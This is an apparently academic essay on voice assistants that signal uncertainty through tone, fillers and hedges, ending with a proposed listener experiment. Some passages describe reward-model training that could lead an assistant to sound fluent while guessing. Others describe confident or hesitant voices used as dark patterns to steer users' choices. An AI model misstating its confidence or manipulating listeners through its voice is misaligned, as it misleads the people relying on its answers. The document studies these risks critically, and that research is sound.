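An "um" can convey that the speaker is struggling or that the answer may be wrong, and the two sides are each talking about a different one of these. Suppose an assistant says "um" only when its model confidence is low, and tells someone that a pharmacy "opens at, um, ten." The "um" falsely suggests that the assistant is struggling, but it correctly warns that the answer may be wrong. A listener who then checks the opening time has not been harmed by the false suggestion, unless the "um" also leads them to credit the machine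 with human qualities such as modesty.

If a company adds "um" to make its assistant charming, the assistant might say "Christmas is on, um, a Friday" when it is 98% confident. The "um" would falsely suggest that the assistant is unsure. The argument that a steady tone misstates certainty doesn't justify this filler, because a steady tone would have been accurate here. Using "um" for charm also makes it less informative when the assistant really is unsure.

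One way to separate the two cases is to ask what would happen if the company explained why its assistant says "um". The first filler would be more useful if users knew it meant the answer might be wrong, while the second would probably be less effective if they knew it was there to make them like the assistant. Liu and colleagues made a similar distinction in one of their prompts, which allows an LLM to use fillers "when they reflect your uncertainty or ongoing thinking" and only if they match its confidence.

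Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate the way people communicate uncertainty, because users find it intuitive, but they don't want to make models seem more human. They consider some human-likeness unavoidable in anything that holds a conversation. Their argument is a reasonable defence of a hedge or a slower pace, but a weaker defence of "um", which makes an assistant sound a good deal more human and can usually be replaced by "I think".

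Not all users will believe that an assistant sounds unsure because it is unsure. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the AI expressed uncertainty. Most (102) thought it couldn't answer the question properly, for instance because it found conflicting information. But a few suspected that it was avoiding liability or trying "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful".

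### Who might misunderstand it

A voice that most people find informative could still mislead others. French, English and Spanish speakers largely agree on which voices sound certain, but there is much less evidence for other languages. Ulmer and colleagues note that how people express uncertainty differs greatly between languages and that research has concentrated on English. Designers also have less freedom to change pitch in a tonal language such as Mandarin.

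Familiarity matters within a language too. Jiang and colleagues found that an accent's intelligibility and listeners' experience with it affected how their brains processed vocal confidence. A user who chooses an assistant with an unfamiliar accent, or who is listening in a second language, may therefore miss signs of doubt in its voice or hear doubt where none was intended.

The apparent gender of the voice can also change how a cue sounds. *Gender stereotypes and social perception of vocal confidence* reports that listeners generally heard "yeah" as less confident than "no", but when they heard several speakers, "yeah" in a female voice raised their confidence ratings. Developers who test a doubtful delivery in one voice therefore can't assume it will work in the assistant's other voices.

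Some autistic people find it harder to interpret tone of voice, so they may miss that an assistant sounds unsure. The Freiburg study found no reliable difference in how autistic and non-autistic adults judged certainty, which is mildly reassuring. But the researchers told participants to judge certainty, and someone asking an assistant for an opening time wouldn't be told what to listen for. The study also used one-word answers, where an "uh" or rising pitch is easier to notice than in a sentence.

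These differences favour putting important doubts into words, with or without a change of tone. People disagree about what words such as "possible" mean, but a listener can ask the assistant what it meant, whereas few people would think to ask about a rise in pitch.

### The cost of sounding less competent

Guyer and colleagues cite research in which people used vocal confidence to judge a speaker's intelligence, expertise and knowledge. A doubtful voice may therefore make an assistant seem less able in general, including on questions it answers well. In the Mandarin study, one participant said that awkward pauses make a speaker seem unconfident, as if they had forgotten something, and another associated them with deception.

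Some of this loss would be deserved, because an assistant that is often wrong should seem less able than one that isn't. Sounding less than certain doesn't always make a speaker less credible, though. Stokes and colleagues cite studies in which people found moderately confident statements more credible and persuasive than very confident ones. They also cite evidence that people found descriptions of medical research more trustworthy when they contained hedges. According to Ulmer and colleagues, trust in speakers who hedged also holds up better when they turn out to be wrong.

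For a company, though, the drawbacks of an assistant that sounds unsure come before the benefits. People may enjoy the voice less from the first day, but they will value its honesty only after they have discovered some errors. Jones and colleagues found that trust in an assistant started high and was then lost, although they had expected people to distrust it until it proved accurate. If users trust an assistant from the start, the company gains little by having it sound unsure early on, particularly if most errors go unnoticed.

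Companies have an incentive to make synthetic voices sound confident, and their marketing reflects it. Microsoft's catalogue, as quoted by Stokes and colleagues, recommends a voice called Eric for "soft-spoken confidence, inspiring trust and reliability". This describes how the voice sounds, and a customer can have it read any text, true or false.

Training can build in the same preference. Developers often train LLMs with reward models, which are programs that predict which answers people will like. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which these programs scored plain statements higher than statements with expressions of certainty, and gave hedged statements negative scores. If people who rate spoken answers also prefer a fluent voice, an assistant trained on their ratings will learn to sound fluent when it is guessing, even if no executive decides that it should. A developer could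 counteract this by rewarding the voice for matching the model's confidence, but some users might like the result less.

### Voices designed to manipulate

Zhang, Chen and colleagues treated vocal confidence as a possible "dark pattern", a design that steers people towards choices that serve someone else's interests. In one task, participants chose between pieces of political information, including a false item that the researchers wanted them to select. They chose it 22.7% of the time when the voice was neutral and 77.3% of the time when it was authoritative. In a shopping task, an authoritative voice raised selection of the targeted product from 2.9% to 35.3%, and an exaggerated version of that voice raised it to 61.7%.

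These effects are far larger than the few percentage points by which a persuasive human voice changed people's choice of task in Van Zant and Berger's experiment. But they come from only 36 participants, with an average age of 22.6. An emotional voice increased selection of the false item from 27.2% to 81.8%, about as much as the authoritative voice did, so listeners may simply have chosen whatever stood out. The authoritative voice also conveyed status, not only certainty. And because the targeted information was always false, we can't tell whether the voice would have helped true information just as much.

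In two experiments, with 343 and 594 participants, Leschanowsky and colleagues varied how quickly a voice assistant said the words "Accept" and "Decline" when it asked for permission to use personal data. This shifted people's choices towards acceptance, though the effect was harder to control than the researchers had predicted. A designer who chooses a rhythm because it sounds pleasant could therefore influence users without meaning to.

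Voices don't always have this effect. Stokes and colleagues mention an experiment by Knight and others in which participants responded to how their partner behaved in an economic game, but different voices made no significant difference to how much they invested. People may pay less attention to how a speaker sounds when they can see what it does, but a user asking a one-off question has no behaviour to observe.

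This research can support arguments both for and against assistants that sound unsure. If a confident voice can push people towards false information, the case for avoiding one when the model is guessing is stronger. But a company that can control how unsure its assistant sounds can also misuse that control. A shopping assistant could hesitate slightly before naming a rival's product and speak firmly about the company's own. Each sentence might be accurate, and the bias would not appear in a transcript.

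Existing law may not reach such cases. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, but only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Leschanowsky and colleagues add that legal rules on deceptive design have largely overlooked voice. As a practical safeguard, developers could record the confidence estimate behind each change of tone, so that an auditor could check whether answers with the same estimate were spoken with the same degree of doubt.

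### Tones and second voices

An assistant could play a short tone before an uncertain answer instead of imitating human doubt. A tone doesn't suggest that anyone is struggling to remember. Listeners are also less likely to mistake it for a poor connection, and a company has little reason to add one just to make the assistant charming.

Players in Komatsu and colleagues' study made some sense of a falling beep without an explanation, but they still accepted about half the suggestions that came with the beep, so its meaning was far from obvious. Phones and speakers already beep for messages, timers and low batteries, and a user could easily mistake another beep for a fault. The assistant would probably have to explain what the beep meant, and a guest wouldn't have heard the explanation.

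An assistant could also use two voices, one for answers in which the system has high confidence and the other for guesses. The second voice could speak a whole answer or only the doubtful part, such as "ten" in "It opens at ten." The contrast would be hard to miss, and neither voice would have to hesitate. But two voices could convey only two levels of confidence, and users would have to remember which voice was which.

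People also bring their own associations to a voice. Stokes and colleagues found signs that listeners trusted forecasts less in some accents than in others. A company that used an unfamiliar accent for uncertain answers would therefore be relying on prejudice to signal uncertainty, and reinforcing it. Using two voices with the same accent and apparent gender would reduce that problem, but listeners could more easily miss the change if the voices were similar.

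## How to test whether an uncertain voice helps listeners

An uncertain voice helps listeners only if they accept an assistant's right answers, and reject or check its wrong ones, more reliably than they do with an ordinary voice. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The usual evaluations wouldn't settle it, because they measure what people think of a voice or an assistant rather than how they act on its answers.

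### Why ratings are not enough

Speech researchers most often ask listeners how natural a voice sounds. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) advise in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* that an evaluation should test the claim a paper makes. They regard "naturalness" as underspecified, since it depends on the context and the listener, and warn that the standard test of it has become saturated. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) offers more detailed ratings, with ten dimensions of speech quality that include intonation, stress and speech rate, but a voice could do well on all ten and still sound certain when its answers are wrong.

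Developers need listeners' ratings of how confident a voice sounds to match it to the model's confidence, but these ratings can be a poor guide to what people do. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged an AI's moves on a board under five conditions. Those who could see the board accepted 30.1% of wrong moves, compared with 78.3% among those who got only generic wording, although the AI seemed almost equally confident to both groups (83.3 and 85.5 out of 100). Two kinds of hedged wording made the AI seem about equally unsure (58.5 and 56.6), yet people accepted 36.4% of wrong moves with one and 50.2% with the other.

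A different problem with trust questionnaires is that people often act against their answers. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI because of its hallucinations and shallow reasoning, but relied on it heavily. Jones and colleagues gave some participants an assistant that was wrong in four consecutive conversations, and told them so each time. In the fifth conversation, 61% still adopted its answer to a question they had been unsure about. Afterwards they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Stated preferences can also have no effect on what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed people's actions when they had an incentive.

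Even an accurate trust score would be hard to interpret without knowing how much trust the assistant deserves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

When trust is measured also matters. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which showing a chatbot's confidence slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy they thought it was. The effect disappeared once they learned whether the response was correct. A questionnaire at the end of a session could therefore miss an effect that was present when people made their decisions.

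### What to record instead

The basic measures are how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Rejecting right answers, known as underreliance, is also a failure. The overall rate of agreement combines the two measures, so it can rise because people accept more right answers or because they accept more wrong ones.

Agreement also doesn't prove that someone relied on the assistant. A person who already believed that the pharmacy opens at ten would have said so anyway. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the AI's. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answers. This design allows two more precise measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when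 their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

This procedure does not suit voice assistants well, because people usually ask a question when they have no answer, and a person who has committed to a guess may defend it. Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting answers to all 30 questions before any conversation began. Another solution is to ask about things that hardly any participant could know, such as opening times in a distant village, so that participants who agree with the assistant are nearly always relying on it.

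The experimenter can also ask listeners for the probability that an answer is right. The question should use those words, because "confidence" is ambiguous. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the response was correct, and others the share of the response that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer.

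Researchers can score these probabilities with the calibration error described earlier for models, and with the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Unlike calibration error, the Brier score also reflects how well a listener can tell which answers are riskier. In the earlier example, a listener who puts 76.5% on every answer is as well calibrated as one who puts 98% on the Christmas answers and 55% on the pharmacy answers. But the first listener's Brier score is 0.180 and the second's is 0.134, which is better because lower scores mean more accurate predictions.

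Many people check an answer when they doubt it, so an experiment should let them do so. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes a simple version, in which people choose between using the AI's response and looking up the answer themselves later. But saying you will check later takes no effort. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record real checks while 199 people answered six questions with a chatbot's help. Of these people, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for every question, and 63 never did. Unless a doubtful voice changed the habits of these two groups, it would affect only the remaining 54 people.

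The experimenter should also record the result of each check, because looking something up doesn't guarantee finding the answer. In the same study, people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but those who visited other websites were not.

The last measure is time, which should include the length of the spoken answer and how long the listener takes to decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that people spent 28.9 seconds on a word puzzle when an AI recommended an answer and 48.5 seconds when it only helped them explore the evidence. Their accuracy didn't differ reliably, so a study that recorded accuracy alone would have missed the main practical difference.

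### Telling better judgement from greater caution

A doubtful voice could reduce the number of wrong answers people accept simply by making them suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory separates this kind of caution from a real ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice from AI. Accepting right advice is a "hit" and accepting wrong advice is a "false alarm". If *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate, then:

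d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.90) is 1.28. The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination, and it is zero when people accept right and wrong answers equally often. The second, c, measures the general tendency to accept answers, and it is negative when people lean towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

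The table applies these formulas to invented results for three voices, with an assistant that is right 80% of the time. A sound decision means accepting a right answer or not accepting a wrong one. With the fixed voice, listeners make sound decisions on 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of their decisions are sound.

| Voice | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Sound decisions |
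|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, confident | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 | 78.0% |
| Uniformly doubtful | 75% | 47% | 0.75 | −0.30 | 70.6% |
| Confidence-tracking | 88% | 45% | 1.30 | −0.52 | 81.4% |

The uniformly doubtful voice makes listeners more cautious without making them better at spotting errors. It cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 47%, but d′ hardly changes. For every 100 answers, listeners accept 4.6 fewer wrong ones and 12 fewer right ones. With the confidence-tracking voice, they accept five fewer wrong ones and only 1.6 fewer right ones. An experimenter who tested only wrong answers would miss this difference and think the uniformly doubtful voice was a success.

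Making listeners more cautious can still be worthwhile. The uniformly doubtful voice would be better than the fixed one if accepting a wrong answer did more than 2.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If both errors did equal harm, the doubtful voice would be better when the assistant was right less than about 61% of the time. But a developer could get the same benefit from any method that made people more suspicious, without making the voice vary with the assistant's certainty.

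Real experiments have produced similar shifts. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a set of words shared a theme. People who received AI recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI, but their d′, which here measured skill at the word task and not at judging the AI, was not reliably different. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, two of three ways of displaying an LLM's uncertainty lowered people's confidence in their own answers, by 0.23 and 0.40 standard deviations. People were more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but the displays didn't reliably change that difference.

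A shift in c can also look like an effect specific to wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues conclude that a warm, friendly chatbot made people agree more with wrong answers. The effect was statistically significant for wrong answers (p = 0.03) and narrowly missed significance for right ones (p = 0.06), but the two estimates were almost the same size (0.72 and 0.66 in log-odds). Warmth may therefore have made people more likely to agree in general, which would be a shift in c.

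People sometimes lean towards rejecting AI advice. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. These rates imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and rejected too much good advice. A listener with no opinion about a pharmacy's opening time would probably accept far more.

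The invented d′ of 1.30 is ambitious. If listeners already have a d′ of 0.76 from their own knowledge, the doubt in the voice is independent of it, and they combine the two perfectly, the doubt they hear would need an AUC of about 0.77 by itself. That is near the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues report for models' own confidence, so with many models, listeners could reach 1.30 only if little information were lost between the model and the listener.

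d′ cannot be calculated directly for someone who accepts every wrong answer, because their false-alarm rate is 1, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so that 12 out of 12 becomes 12.5 out of 13, or 96%. The formula for d′ also assumes that people's impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A simpler measure, used in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, subtracts the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for right ones. That gives 20 points for the fixed voice, 28 for the uniformly doubtful one and 43 for the tracking one, which makes uniform doubt look mildly helpful. Since the two measures can disagree, an experiment should include a condition that rules out general caution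 directly, rather than depend on either formula.

### A proposed experiment

The experiment would compare four versions of the same assistant, each heard by a separate group of listeners. Separate groups are necessary because people who learned to ignore hesitation in one version might keep ignoring it in the next.

| Condition | What listeners hear | What a comparison with the tracking voice tests |
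|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Every answer in the usual confident voice | Whether tracking improves on an ordinary assistant |
| Tracking | Prosody that follows model confidence | |
| Shuffled | The same mixture of sure and unsure deliveries, assigned to answers at random | Whether it matters which answers sound unsure |
| Worded uncertainty | The usual voice, with hedges that follow model confidence | Whether prosody does better than words |

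The shuffled condition is the most important control. Its listeners hear the same amount of hesitation as those who hear the tracking voice, so the two versions should seem equally novel, varied and natural, and equally unsure on average. If the tracking voice leads to better decisions, it must be because it sounds unsure about the right answers. The software should shuffle the deliveries separately for each listener, so that one lucky arrangement can't influence the whole group.

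For a fair comparison, the worded and tone-of-voice conditions should use the same confidence estimate and the same number of levels. Relying on the model's spontaneous hedges would make words look worse than they need to, because those hedges are a weak guide to accuracy. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked to, and that these hedges separated right from wrong with an AUC of only 0.56. Pilot listeners should also confirm that "I think it opens at ten" suggests about the same probability as the matching tone of voice.

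Each listener would hear 60 answers, 48 right and 12 wrong. The wrong answers should be real errors from a current model, along with the model's confidence in each. If the experimenters wrote the errors themselves, they would also have to invent the confidence levels, and could choose ones that made the tracking voice seem as helpful as they wanted. Seven of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis simulated the AI.

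Real errors are getting harder to collect. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier models had answered wrongly, but current models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves. They also made the chatbot give wrong answers half the time. This provides more data on errors, but people who encounter that many may become more suspicious than they would be at home, which is a reason to keep the error rate realistic.

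Listeners should earn money for good decisions and give up some of it to check an answer. For example, they could earn 10 pence for accepting a right answer, nothing for accepting a wrong one, and 8 pence for checking, which would always reveal whether the answer was right. When 80% of answers are right, accepting every answer and checking every answer both earn 8 pence per answer on average. Listeners can earn more only by telling some of the risky answers from the safe ones.

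Higher earnings alone would not prove that the tracking voice works. If listeners accepted answers at the rates in the invented example and checked the rest instead of rejecting them, they would earn 8.32 pence per answer with the fixed voice, 8.45 with the uniformly doubtful voice and 8.69 with the tracking voice. Uniform doubt raises earnings slightly here because checking costs little. The shuffled condition would show how much of any gain came from this extra caution.

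Payment doesn't guarantee that people will be careful, either. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 314 people answered difficult questions about films. They declined to answer 36% of the time without AI, but only 6% when they could ask an AI tool. In a further study of 812 people, AI advice still had this effect when accuracy was rewarded. The button for checking an answer should therefore be as prominent as the one for accepting it.

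Listeners would hear the 60 answers in three blocks of 20, with feedback on each answer only in the second block. The first block would show whether people understand the voice without training, and the third whether they remember what they learned. People can learn quickly from feedback when an assistant is consistently right or wrong. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who disagreed with an always-right assistant adopted its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. With an always-wrong assistant, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. Feedback on an assistant that is right 80% of the time would be less consistent, so learning would probably take longer.

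Cooper and colleagues warn that listeners' preferences for a speaker can distort comparisons between systems, so every voice should appear in every condition, at the same loudness. They recommend recruiting listeners who match the intended users. For a voice assistant, that means including people who are doing something else while they listen.

The experiment should also run in several languages, with the voice settings fitted separately in each. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* found that people relied more on strongly worded answers than on weaker ones in every language tested, but the effect of prosody might not be as consistent.

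The number of listeners needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If listeners' acceptance rates for wrong answers had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 200 listeners per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight points between two conditions. Detecting a four-point difference would take about four times as many. Comparing languages or single blocks would take even more listeners, since each block contains only about four wrong answers.

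### Results that would count against the idea

The clearest evidence against a confidence-tracking voice would be that it improved discrimination no more than the shuffled voice did. Even if both did better than the fixed voice, the benefit would then come from general caution. If the tracking voice improved discrimination only after feedback, people would be learning it as a code. A beep might then work just as well, and the argument that people understand vocal doubt naturally would be much weaker.

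A tracking voice could also make the model's most confident errors more persuasive, a harm that an average would hide. The experimenters should compare how often people accept these errors in the tracking and fixed conditions. If acceptance rose from 70% to 80%, the voice might still be useful overall, but it would be unsuitable where a single confident error could be disastrous.

If worded hedges led listeners to the same decisions in the same time, developers would have little reason to build the more complicated tracking voice. The tracking voice would need to help listeners tell right answers from wrong ones better than hedges do, or equally well in less time.

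Cooper and colleagues caution against calling two systems equivalent just because a test found no significant difference, since a weak test can easily miss a real one. Before collecting data, the experimenters should publish their predictions, as Jones and colleagues did, and state the smallest improvement they would consider worthwhile. If they chose four points, a confidence interval from −2 to +3 would be evidence against a worthwhile improvement, while one from −5 to +11 would be inconclusive.
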